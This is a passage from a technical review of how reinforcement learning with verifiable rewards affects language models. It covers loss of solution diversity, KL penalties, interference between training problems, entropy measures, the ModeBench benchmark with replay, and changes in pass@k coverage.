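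d'Aliberti and colleagues tried six values of β between 0.001 and 0.3 on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, using tasks in which a program can tell different solutions apart. They measured diversity as the chance that two correct responses to a problem contain different solutions. On average, a higher β preserved more diversity and lowered pass@8.

The effect of β on diversity contradicts the prediction, which suggests that real runs don't reach the best policy. During training, the penalty counteracts the feedback loop by pulling the ratio between common and rare solutions back towards its starting value, and a larger β strengthens this pull. The program estimates the penalty from rollouts, so the penalty can't directly make a solution more likely once it has stopped appearing. Sinha and colleagues also describe the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

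How much diversity the KL penalty can preserve depends on the reference model. In a task about choosing ingredients for a snack, the untrained model already had a high diversity of 0.91. Training without a penalty reduced this to zero, but training with a penalty of β = 0.3 left it at 0.93 and gave a pass@8 of 82.5 percent. The researchers' own method, which keeps retraining the model on one stored example of each solution it has found, did worse on both measures, with a diversity of 0.56 and a pass@8 of 79.7 percent.

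In an equation-solving task, the same β gave a diversity of only 0.10 and a pass@8 of 20.7 percent, while the method with stored examples gave 0.04 and 81.6 percent. The penalty eliminated most of the achievable accuracy and added very little diversity. These results come from one small model, and a larger model that starts with higher accuracy should lose less to a strong penalty.

Many developers of RLVR models set β to zero. The KL-regularised objective can't explain a loss of diversity in those runs or the fall in entropy that Cui and colleagues measured in 11 models trained without a KL penalty.

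## How training on some problems suppresses answers to others

A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so reinforcing a familiar approach on one problem also changes what the model tries on others. By contrast, an update on one problem leaves every other problem unchanged in a table with one logit for each answer.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, write the effect of a small update as

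Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η × K × A.

The formula gives the change in the log-probability of response y′ to problem x′ after an update on response y to a different problem x, with advantage A and learning rate η. K is the dot product of the two responses' gradients, where a response's gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises its log-probability fastest. Reinforcing y makes y′ more likely if K is positive and less likely if K is negative. With η = 0.01, A = 1.73 and K = −2, y′ loses about 3 percent of its probability, even though the training program never sampled it.

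### Lost variety on unsolved problems

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that training on solved questions also reduces the variety of a model's answers to unsolved ones. It compared the number of distinct final answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B gave to each training question during GRPO with the number in equally many samples from the untrained models. On questions still without a correct answer, the models in training gave fewer distinct answers. If problems were independent, the models would have kept answering these questions as they did before training, because groups without a correct response carry no reward signal. The models in training solved new questions faster at first, but ended with fewer solved in total than the untrained models.

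The KL penalty in these runs can't explain the loss, since it pulls answers back towards the untrained model. Part of the difference could come from selection, because the trained and untrained models may have left different questions unsolved.

### Negative interference and "winner-take-all"

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect on correct answers directly. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They sampled four responses to each problem before training, then tracked the log-probability of the correct ones during training.

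That log-probability fell, and it fell by more per update as training went on. Each batch held only 64 problems, so nearly all of the change in one step came from training on other problems. The researchers call this negative interference. In the 1.5B model, accuracy rose throughout, but average pass@256 on four benchmarks dropped below the untrained model's after about 300 steps. Between pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in log-probability went with larger drops in pass@128.

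Accuracy on each problem is better evidence of lost ability than a lower probability for particular texts, because the model may now write the same solution in other words. On the MATH500 problems where accuracy rose most, correct solutions were already fairly likely before training. On those where accuracy fell most, correct solutions were unlikely at first, and training made them even less likely. Nguyen and colleagues call this pattern "winner-take-all".

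Their best example concerns the Qwen models, which reason either in Python code or in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and the models switched to it almost entirely, even on Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems on which code had worked better. The 1.5B model's accuracy on Minerva still rose from 16.8 to 24.0 percent, but its pass@256 fell from 70.7 to 65.1 percent. Shao and colleagues had seen a Qwen2.5-Math model shift towards code when trained with random rewards, so training doesn't always move Qwen models towards ordinary language.

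Clipping doesn't prevent this spread, because it acts only on tokens in the current batch. The share of probability ratios outside the clipping range stayed stable for those tokens but kept growing for the stored responses.

*ReSI-Math* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the model trains on one problem at a time. Retraining on a single problem raised the model's score on that problem from 11 to 16 correct responses out of 16, but its score on a related family of problems fell from 64 out of 64 to 23. Ordinary training mixes many problems in each batch, which should make such swings smaller.

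### Semantic coupling

Fan and colleagues attribute concentration within a problem to small groups of samples. They also theorize that it spreads between problems through what they call semantic coupling. Similar problems have similar gradients, so a preference for the sampled answers to one carries over to the others.

Their formal claim concerns two related problems and assumes that small updates act linearly. After an update on the first problem, they derive a minimum logit increase on the second problem for an answer that appeared in the first problem's group, and a maximum increase for one that did not. The ratio of the two is approximately

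N × [s × (λ/ρ + G − 1) − 1],

where N is the number of times the answer appeared, s its share of the total push, and G the group size. λ measures how strongly a response's gradient aligns with itself, and ρ how strongly it aligns with the gradients of other responses. With N = 4, s = 0.2, G = 8 and λ/ρ = 2, the answer that appeared gains at least 3.2 times as much as the one that didn't. The softmax then shifts probability from the second to the first, even if both are correct.

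Fan and colleagues trained a small classifier with the labels Cat, Dog, Persian and Siamese. They showed it only Persian cats and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian". Its probability of labelling a Siamese cat "Siamese" fell sharply, and fell faster when the two breeds had more similar features. Larger groups also made this probability fall faster, although they slowed the collapse onto one label for Persian cats.

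The experiment shows that collapse can spread, but it doesn't confirm the formula. Similarity between the two problems multiplies both bounds, so it cancels out of the ratio. Fan and colleagues attribute the faster fall to a higher λ/ρ, but in their own appendix λ/ρ drops from 1.72 for the least similar breeds to 1.38 for the most similar. A simpler explanation is that similarity enlarges both logit changes, which widens the gap between them. The test is also unusually harsh, because "Siamese" is a wrong answer for a Persian cat, while two mathematics problems that share a method conflict less.

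### Hard problems without a learning signal

Interference does the most harm to problems that produce too little gradient to counteract it. If the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, all eight responses fail in 92 percent of groups, and every advantage in those groups is zero. *Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that other baselines computed from the group don't help. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a standard set of training problems, and fewer than half yielded a correct response in 32 attempts.

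With a KL penalty, groups of responses that all succeed or all fail still affect the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines 190 problems on which 512 responses had either all succeeded or all failed. The penalty dominated the update on these problems, so training kept the policy near the reference model instead of improving it.

The mathematical basis is older than GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that

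‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3).

The left side is the size of the expected reward's gradient on prompt x. L is the response length, γ limits how much a change in the parameters can change the logits, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses. For a pass-or-fail reward, σ = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. The factor σ^(2/3) is 0.63 for a problem with p = 0.5 and 0.046 for a harder one with p = 0.0001, so the upper limit on the gradient is about 14 times lower for the harder problem.

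The theorem covers the expected gradient, so it holds even with unlimited samples. GRPO partly offsets the effect by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, except when all rewards are equal. The Adam optimizer doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the combined gradient of a batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes a tiny share.

Razin and colleagues tested whether bad luck in sampling was the whole explanation. They built classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the gradient exactly, without sampling. Reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on inputs where the model gave almost all its probability to wrong labels. Supervised training, which shows the model the right label, succeeded quickly.

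*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) restates the result for GRPO groups and reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every response failed and the model's relative performance. This is weak evidence that the missing training signal on those problems hurts performance, since a worse model fails on more problems anyway.

A model may also fail to learn a problem that it sometimes answers correctly. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that three small models initially solved less than 10 percent of the time. For 17 to 30 percent of these problems, depending on the model, the model gave some correct responses during training but its success rate stayed below 10 percent in all three runs. Guaranteeing one correct response in every group of eight didn't help, and neither did using groups of 64. Many of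 the correct responses reached the right number through faulty reasoning, so reinforcing them taught the model little of general use.

### Why easier problems supply most of the update

In GRPO, the total positive advantage in a group of eight responses averages 3.30 for a problem the model solves 30 percent of the time, but only 0.21, about a sixteenth as much, for one it solves 1 percent of the time. The average is also 0.21 for a problem it solves 99 percent of the time, so most of the update comes from problems the model solves fairly often but not always.

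Training on different easy problems also moves the model's weights in similar directions. Chen, He and Zhao found that the gradients of correct responses to easy problems had cosine similarities above 0.7 in Qwen2.5-0.5B (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated directions). A hundred gradients of length 1 with pairwise similarity 0.7 add up to a gradient of length 84, compared with 10 if they were unrelated. The problems that the model failed to learn had gradients unlike those of any other group.

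This suggests neglect more than suppression, because an update in an unrelated direction neither helps nor harms much. Chen, He and Zhao also report little interference between correct and incorrect responses. But their test doesn't measure how reinforcing a correct answer to one problem affects correct answers to another. Their model also rarely solved the hard problems to begin with, so its success rate on them couldn't fall much, whereas the problems that got worse in Nguyen and colleagues' runs started with some success.

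Qu and colleagues tested whether training on easy problems interferes with learning to solve hard ones. They trained a model on 256 hard problems alone, then on a mixture of those and 256 problems that it solved about 30 percent of the time. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off below the run with hard problems alone. When the added problems were ones it solved about 60 percent of the time, it solved even fewer hard problems. They attribute this to ray interference, a term from *Ray Interference* (2019), a paper on reinforcement learning in general. The term describes how learning stalls when several tasks share parameters and the policy's own behaviour determines the training data. Success on one task then brings more reward on that task, while progress on the others almost stops.

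### Filtering, reweighting and regularization

Dynamic sampling, from *DAPO*, discards groups in which all rewards are equal and samples other prompts until the batch is full. Every group then contributes to the update, but generating the discarded responses has already used compute, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. Its method estimates each prompt's difficulty beforehand and keeps only prompts of medium difficulty. In tests on web-search agents, *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) finds that keeping only groups with mixed rewards, without also choosing better questions, performs about as well as plain GRPO.

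This kind of filtering saves computation but doesn't help the model solve the hardest problems, because it removes them from training. RL-ZVP, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes, instead gives tokens in uniform groups non-zero advantages based on entropy. These advantages can keep training going, but they contain no information about which untried answer is correct.

Fan and colleagues keep all prompts but reweight them by multiplying the advantage of each correct response by the number of wrong responses in its group. In a group of eight, the advantage of a lone correct response rises from +2.65 to +18.5, while that of each of seven correct responses stays at +0.38, so easy problems lose influence only relative to hard ones.

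On six mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average pass@8 of three Qwen3 models by 1.9 to 2.4 percentage points over GRPO, and their accuracy by 1.4 to 1.6 points. For the 8B model, pass@8 on MATH500 rose from 91.4 to 94.5 percent. Discarding the easiest quarter of the training problems raised it only to 92.1 percent. Fan and colleagues suggest that easy problems still help a model retain what it can do. They report scores from each method's best checkpoint, so readers can't tell whether performance declined later.

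Nguyen and colleagues combine filtering with regularization in a method called SELF. It trains only on problems where the greedy response, built from the most likely token at each step, is wrong, and adds a forward KL penalty relative to the base model. The table shows results on Minerva, in percent.

| Model | Pass@1: base, GRPO, SELF | Pass@256: base, GRPO, SELF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8, 24.0, 23.1 | 70.7, 65.1, 68.8 |
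| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6, 29.4, 30.4 | 66.9, 60.7, 71.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3, 15.8, 17.0 | 49.3, 50.7, 57.4 |

SELF kept most or all of GRPO's accuracy and did better when the model had many attempts at each problem. Training took about as long, because generating the extra greedy responses took roughly as much time as the smaller updates saved. SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, so it's unclear from this comparison which change helped. SELF also gets no training signal from problems on which every sampled response fails.

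For those problems, the model needs correct answers from elsewhere, such as hints or worked solutions. Razin and colleagues found that higher learning rates, higher temperatures and entropy bonuses did not improve training on a question-answering task. A short supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised the reward from 0.10 to 0.54. Using labelled answers for 1 percent of the inputs and 40 percent of the usual supervised steps was enough to reach 96 percent of the reward from a full supervised phase. But their models, GPT-2 and T5, often didn't understand the task at first, which a few examples can fix. Chen, He and Zhao gave Qwen2.5-0.5B correct solutions to 200 of the mathematics problems it had failed to learn through reinforcement learning, and it still didn't learn them.

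## Whether lower entropy means fewer distinct solutions

When a model stops giving wrong answers, its entropy has to fall, even if it keeps every correct solution it had before. This effect can be large because most problems have far more wrong answers than correct ones. A fall in entropy therefore doesn't necessarily mean a loss of exploration, though researchers often read it that way.

### Separating accuracy from variety

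Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, make the objection exact. Sampling a response amounts to deciding whether it will be correct and then picking one from the correct or the wrong responses. The entropy of a policy on a prompt is therefore

H = h(ρ) + ρ × H_correct + (1 − ρ) × H_wrong.

Here ρ is the policy's accuracy on the prompt, and h(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) is the uncertainty about whether a response will be correct. H_correct is the entropy among correct responses, and H_wrong is the entropy among wrong ones. Only H_correct depends on the variety of correct responses.

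Suppose a prompt has four correct answers and 64 wrong ones, and the policy spreads its probability evenly within each set. The table compares this policy with two possible results of training.

| Policy | Accuracy | Entropy among correct answers | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 1.39 | 4.03 |
| After training, four correct answers equally likely | 95% | 1.39 | 1.72 |
| After training, one correct answer has 97% of the correct share | 95% | 0.17 | 0.57 |

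In the second row, the policy has lost more than half of its entropy but none of its variety. In the third row, two-thirds of the fall in entropy comes from higher accuracy and one-third from the policy concentrating on one correct answer. A developer who saw only the total fall couldn't tell how much came from each.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on competition mathematics and found that wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Rising accuracy alone would therefore lower overall entropy, which partly explains the close fit between entropy and accuracy that Cui and colleagues found. It would also lower average token entropy, which most training programs record. Yu and colleagues show that this measure is the average of the token entropies of correct and wrong responses, weighted by accuracy, and they too found higher values in wrong responses.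 Comparing entropy is therefore fair only between models of similar accuracy.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the objection has limits. Moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones can only raise the chance of solving a problem, so it can't explain why pass@k falls in some studies. The objection also fails on problems the model never learns to solve. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small Qwen models and grouped them by final answer. After RLVR, the final answers had lower entropy at every level of difficulty, even on questions the untrained model had almost never solved. On hard questions, the trained models often settled on a wrong answer.

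Huang and colleagues also trained the same Qwen3 model on its own responses to school mathematics problems, giving every response a reward of 1 so that accuracy could not affect training. The average update was zero, yet entropy fell over the run. They prove that sampling noise alone lowers entropy on average if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the possible updates. The test shows that noise can narrow a policy, but it does not measure how much this happens in ordinary training. In GRPO, equal rewards cause no update. In their reinforcement-learning runs, subtracting a baseline from the rewards also slowed the loss of entropy.

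If only the entropy among correct responses matters, a penalty can preserve that entropy and let the rest fall. Huang and colleagues propose such a penalty, called Conditional KL. For each correct response in a group, it computes the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, subtracts the average log-ratio of all the correct responses, and penalises the difference. It ignores wrong responses. If the probabilities of two correct answers double from 0.30 and 0.03 to 0.60 and 0.06, both log-ratios equal the average and there is no penalty, whereas the ordinary KL penalty would resist the change. If only the common answer's probability doubles, Conditional KL lowers that answer's reward and raises the rare answer's.

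With a coefficient of 1, Conditional KL preserved the entropy among correct responses about as well as an ordinary KL penalty of 0.3, and it had higher accuracy throughout 20 passes over the data. A model trained without either penalty did best on problems like its training problems but collapsed on a much harder set. These comparisons used one random seed.

### Many wordings, one solution

Even the entropy among correct responses doesn't measure the number of distinct solutions, because it also includes differences in wording. Yu and colleagues therefore split it again, into the entropy over solution modes and the average entropy of responses within a mode.

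Wording can contribute much more to entropy than the choice of method does. Suppose a model always uses the same method but, at 50 points in its solution, chooses with equal probability between two equally good words. It can write more than a quadrillion different correct responses, with an entropy of 50 × log 2 = 34.7. An even choice among four methods would add only log 4 = 1.4. If training removed three of those methods, the entropy among correct responses would fall by about 4 percent.

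Some measures of diversity also fail to distinguish new methods from new wording. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with entropy bonuses of different strengths and measured what share of the five-token sequences in its responses was unique. The average rank correlation between this share and entropy was 0.88. But a new phrase raises the share as readily as a new method does, so the correlation is weak evidence that higher entropy means more distinct solutions.

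*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that average token entropy rose in some RLVR models while their final answers became less varied. Those answers include wrong ones, so higher accuracy may account for some of the lost variety. Still, a developer who monitored only token entropy would have concluded that these models were exploring more.

Counting distinct solutions requires deciding which responses are meaningfully different. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), 22 people judged 105 pairs of responses. A measure based on shared vocabulary had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the majority's judgments, and one based on numerical representations of meaning reached 0.78. Language models given instructions on which differences mattered for each kind of task reached 0.90 to 0.94. The study left out mathematics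 problems because the judges lacked the training to compare solutions.

Yu and colleagues sorted mathematics solutions by strategy, with a human audit of the sorting. They computed an effective number of strategies, which gives rare ones less weight, and compared it before and after training. Depending on the training method, the 3B models kept between 83.7 and 99.9 percent of their effective number of strategies, and the 7B models kept between 85.9 and 96.2 percent. Models trained with GTPO, which drove entropy almost to zero, kept the least at both sizes. But the 3B model trained with Clip-Cov kept 96.0 percent despite ending with one of the lowest entropies at that size.

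Methods that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64. At 7B, ranking the methods by either measure gave the same order, though that comparison covers only five methods with one run each. Single-attempt accuracy did not follow this pattern. At 7B, DAPO kept slightly fewer strategies than GRPO but solved 77.2 percent of MATH500 on the first try, compared with 71.8 percent for GRPO.

### How ModeBench recognises a solution

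ModeBench, the benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues, doesn't need a judge. Its tasks have several correct solutions, and the program that checks a response also identifies which solution it contains, so rewording a response can't make it count as new. Its five types of task include the graph colouring, equation-solving and snack tasks from the earlier experiments.

| Task | What the model has to do | When two responses count as the same solution | Known solutions per problem |
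|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Finish colouring a graph so that connected points differ | They assign the same colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | They do the same calculation, apart from swapping the two sides of an addition or multiplication | 4.5 |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each given number | They return the same list of divisors | 229 |
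| MathIR | Choose algebraic steps that solve an equation for x | They pass through the same intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | They use the same ingredients | 18.2 |

The last column gives averages for the test problems at the easiest of five levels. In one Countdown problem, the model has to make 18 from 3, 6 and 9. (3 + 6) + 9 and 9 × 6 / 3 count as different solutions, but 9 + (6 + 3) counts as the same solution as (3 + 6) + 9. In one Python problem, the function has to return a divisor for each of 18, 82, 91 and 93, other than 1 and the number itself. There are four choices for 18 and two for each of the others, so the problem has 32 solutions. Functions that return the same four divisors count as the same solution, even if their code is very different.

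In Countdown and MathIR, different solutions are different ways to reach the same result, while in the other tasks they are different answers. None of the tasks involves a long written argument, so the benchmark can't measure whether a model reasons in different ways before it answers.

### The chance that two correct answers differ

d'Aliberti and colleagues measure variety with pairwise correct-mode diversity, or PCMD:

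PCMD = 1 − Σ q²,

where q is a solution's share of the policy's correct responses. If someone draws two correct responses at random, the chance that both contain a given solution is q². Summing over all solutions gives the chance that the two responses match, and PCMD is the chance that they differ. It is 0.75 for four equally common solutions and 0.06 if one of the four has 97 percent of the correct share. The researchers also convert it into an effective number of modes, 1/(1 − PCMD), which is 4 in the even case and 1.06 in the lopsided one.

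In practice the program counts pairs of correct responses. If six of eight responses are correct, four with one solution and two with another, those six form 15 pairs. Eight of the pairs contain different solutions, so the estimate is 8/15, or about 0.53.

Counting the distinct correct solutions in a sample would be simpler, but the count rises with accuracy. Suppose a policy is correct 10 percent of the time and divides its correct responses evenly between two solutions. Eight responses contain 0.67 distinct correct solutions on average. After training, the policy is correct 90 percent of the time but uses one solution in 95 percent of its correct responses. The average count nearly doubles to 1.31, while PCMD falls from 0.50 to 0.10. Higher accuracy alone can't lower PCMD, so PCMD is a suitable test of the objection about wrong answers.

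### Diversity before and after training

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each task type with three algorithms: GRPO, a variant called Dr. GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, and MaxRL, which gives more weight to successes on problems where they are rare. Each of the 15 combinations had five runs, which made eight passes over 384 training problems. On new problems, PCMD was lower after training in 14 of the 15 combinations. The untrained model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, the number was as low as 22.

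PCMD fell more in smaller models. With GRPO and Dr. GRPO, it fell by about 99 percent on average in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and by 51 to 65 percent in Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. In the Dr. GRPO runs, the share of correct responses rose for every model on every task while variety declined.

One possible flaw is that PCMD requires at least two correct responses to a problem, so the average covers a different set of problems once a model starts to solve harder ones. To address this for graph colouring and PantryPlan, the researchers took 64 new responses per problem and used only problems with enough correct responses both before and after training. Dr. GRPO lowered PCMD for all three models on both tasks, in all 30 comparisons of individual runs.

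These losses are far larger than the loss of mathematical strategies in the runs of Yu and colleagues. Differences in training may explain some of the gap. Yu and colleagues made a single pass over 8,000 varied problems, while ModeBench runs make eight passes over the same few hundred, so the feedback loop between sampling and reinforcement has more time to affect each problem. The size of the loss on ModeBench is therefore a poor guide to how much is lost when training on broad data.

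### Finished models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven frontier models from 2026, taking eight responses to each problem at the three easiest levels. Apart from the Python task, where some models refused to answer or used the wrong format, every model solved at least 97 percent of the problems at each level. Average PCMD ranged from 0.14 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.32 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, or 1.17 to 1.47 effective modes. The most diverse of the models with fewer than two billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.57, though it solved only 27 percent of its problems.

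These tests measure finished models, so they can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other training stages, which could also have narrowed the models' solutions. Some of the narrowness also came from the instructions, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave noticeably more varied solutions when the researchers removed a hint about the order of steps from the MathIR prompt. Turning off explicit reasoning raised the PCMD of Grok 4.3 from 0.15 to 0.36 but lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol from 0.23 to 0.15.

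Users can recover some variety without retraining by sampling from two models instead of one. For all 21 pairs of models, four responses from each model contained more distinct solutions, on average, than eight responses from one. Raising the temperature is less dependable. With reasoning off, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's temperature from 0 to 2 increased distinct solutions per problem from 0.67 to 1.15 but lowered the share of correct responses from 62 to 56 percent. At a temperature of 1.5, most of Kimi K3's responses hit the length limit, and its accuracy dropped from 97 to 21 percent.

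### Practising every solution equally

To keep practising solutions that no longer appear in new rollouts, d'Aliberti and colleagues store an example of each, a technique called replay. Their main method, Re:Max, adds it to MaxRL:

1. The training program samples 16 responses to a problem and computes the usual update.
2. If a correct response contains a solution that is new for this problem, the program stores that response. It keeps one example of each solution, up to 16 per problem.
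3. At each update, it takes the next problem in rotation that has stored examples.
4. It raises the average log-probability per token of those examples, with equal weight for each, alongside the usual update.

In a simplified model, a table with one logit per solution, replay changes a stored solution's logit in proportion to 1/k − π, where k is the number of stored solutions and π is the solution's current probability. With four stored solutions, this difference is +0.24 for a solution at probability 0.01 and −0.35 for one at 0.60. As a solution becomes rarer, the push from replay stays strong, whereas reinforcement from new rollouts shrinks towards zero. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that no stored solution can disappear in this model.

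The table shows each algorithm's gains from replay. Pass@8 gains are in percentage points, averaged over the five tasks. PCMD gains are averaged over the tasks with enough correct responses to measure PCMD.

| Model | Dr. GRPO: pass@8 | Dr. GRPO: PCMD | MaxRL: pass@8 | MaxRL: PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +33.7 | +0.29 | +30.7 | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | +44.2 | +0.27 | +13.3 | +0.05 |
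| Qwen2.5-3B | +27.9 | +0.13 | +15.4 | +0.09 |

Replay added only 1.1 percent to the total running time for the smallest model. Without replay, the same model's PCMD stayed near zero even with 50 percent more rollouts, whether they were used for longer training or for larger groups.

Part of the improvement comes simply from replaying past successes. When the program stored only the first solution to each problem, the smallest model still got 58 percent of the gain in PCMD and most of the gain in pass@8. The algorithms without replay were also weak baselines on some tasks. On the Python task, only 1.5 percent of the smallest model's groups contained both correct and wrong responses, so Dr. GRPO got almost no training signal, while replay could keep training the model on stored examples.

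Results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with one run per task, were uneven. On MathIR, MaxRL alone collapsed and ended with no correct responses, while Re:Max reached a pass@8 of 74 percent with almost no variety. On PantryPlan, the two ended with about the same results. The gains also depend on what counts as a different solution. If the program treats a divisor and its partner, such as 2 and 9 for 18, as the same choice, most of the extra Python solutions from replay disappear on harder problems.

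d'Aliberti and colleagues tested the practical value of this variety by changing the task after the model had answered. They withdrew one option, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of four correct responses was still valid. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the chance by 20 percentage points in graph colouring and by 8 to 10 points in Countdown, Python and PantryPlan. It made no real difference in MathIR.

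Replay can keep only solutions that the model has found at least once, and it needs a program that can tell different solutions apart. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem can't do this. On four standard mathematics benchmarks with such checkers, adding replay to MaxRL raised or lowered pass@32 by at most about three points.

### When narrowing is harmless or useful

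Whether a loss of variety matters depends on the task. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types according to which differences a user would care about. A request for the largest Spanish-speaking country has one right answer, so variety can only do harm, but different correct answers are useful when someone asks for any Spanish-speaking country. Solutions to a mathematics problem may use different methods but should reach the same result. A system that encouraged variety on every task could give false accounts of historical events.

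Creative writing and brainstorming are at the other extreme. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats predictable, repetitive output as the main failure in these tasks, although some users want a model to keep to their own style.

Narrower wording is often welcome because a model that settles on one clear format loses entropy without losing any solution methods, and its answers become easier to read and check. Some correct solutions are worse than others in ways the reward doesn't measure. d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that a solution can pass the checking program and still be risky or expensive, and PCMD gives it the same credit as a good one.

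Variety can also conflict with reliability. Suppose one method gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent. For a user who gets a single response, the model should always use the better method, since an even mixture would be right only 75 percent of the time. With two attempts, the best choice depends on why the methods fail. If failures are random, using the better method twice succeeds 99 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for using each method once. But if each method always fails on certain problems, and the two sets of problems are unrelated, repeating the better method still solves only 90 percent, while trying both solves 96 percent.

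## Whether training shrinks the set of problems a model can solve

A model that drops one of two methods can still solve problems where either works, but not problems where only the dropped method works. To find out how often this happens, researchers give a model hundreds of attempts at each problem, before and after training, and compare its coverage, the number of problems it solves at least once. Yue and colleagues made this comparison in 2025, and most later work on coverage extends or disputes theirs.

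### The crossover in pass@k

Yue and colleagues ran mathematics tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and versions of these models that other developers had trained with GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME 2024, and each model made between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested two programming models and one that solves mathematics problems that include diagrams.

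To estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which c are correct, researchers calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of 256 attempts is correct, the estimate is 0.004 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 128 and 1 for k = 256. At the largest k, a problem counts as solved whether the model got it right once or 200 times.

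With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than their base models. Two of the strongest led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024. But the base models gained more from extra attempts and overtook the trained models after tens or hundreds of them. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. The base models also started behind and then overtook the trained models on programming and on problems with diagrams.

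Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using six algorithms on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The results were less one-sided. At k = 256, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model on MATH500, and three of the six did so on 821 new Omni-MATH problems. The researchers then extended the GRPO run. The table shows the results in percent.

| GRPO training | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
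|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when coverage hardly changed. After that, accuracy rose slowly and coverage fell. By step 450, the trained model solved about 43 fewer of the new Omni-MATH problems than the base model did.

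Some of the loss in pass@k comes from the trained model's narrow sampling. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Training with groups of 32 rollouts instead of 8 also helped slightly. Adding a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) left accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much worse.

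### Were the solutions already in the base model?

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model quicker to find solutions that the base model would have found with more attempts, but doesn't teach it new ways to reason. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one block of programming problems for which they list results, the trained model failed four problems that the base model had solved and solved one new one.

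They also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token and is low for predictable text. For each of two AIME problems, they sampled 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained model. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the more predictable of the base model's own responses, so the base model could plausibly have written them.

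Two problems is a very small sample, and perplexity is a poor test of whether a model could find a solution, because a few unlikely tokens can make a solution practically impossible to sample while barely raising its perplexity. Suppose a model gives each token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of 1.11. If ten of those tokens had a probability of 0.01 instead, perplexity would rise only to 1.16, but the solution would be about 3 × 10^19 times less likely.

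*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It finds that RLVR changes the model's final output distribution but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect from RLVR. A 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. So a model of this size can learn to solve more problems than its base version can, and pass@k can detect the improvement. But the distilled model got its new solutions from a much larger model, whereas a model trained with RLVR has to find them by sampling its own outputs.

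### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries 64 percent of the time, so a base model's high pass@k could partly be luck.

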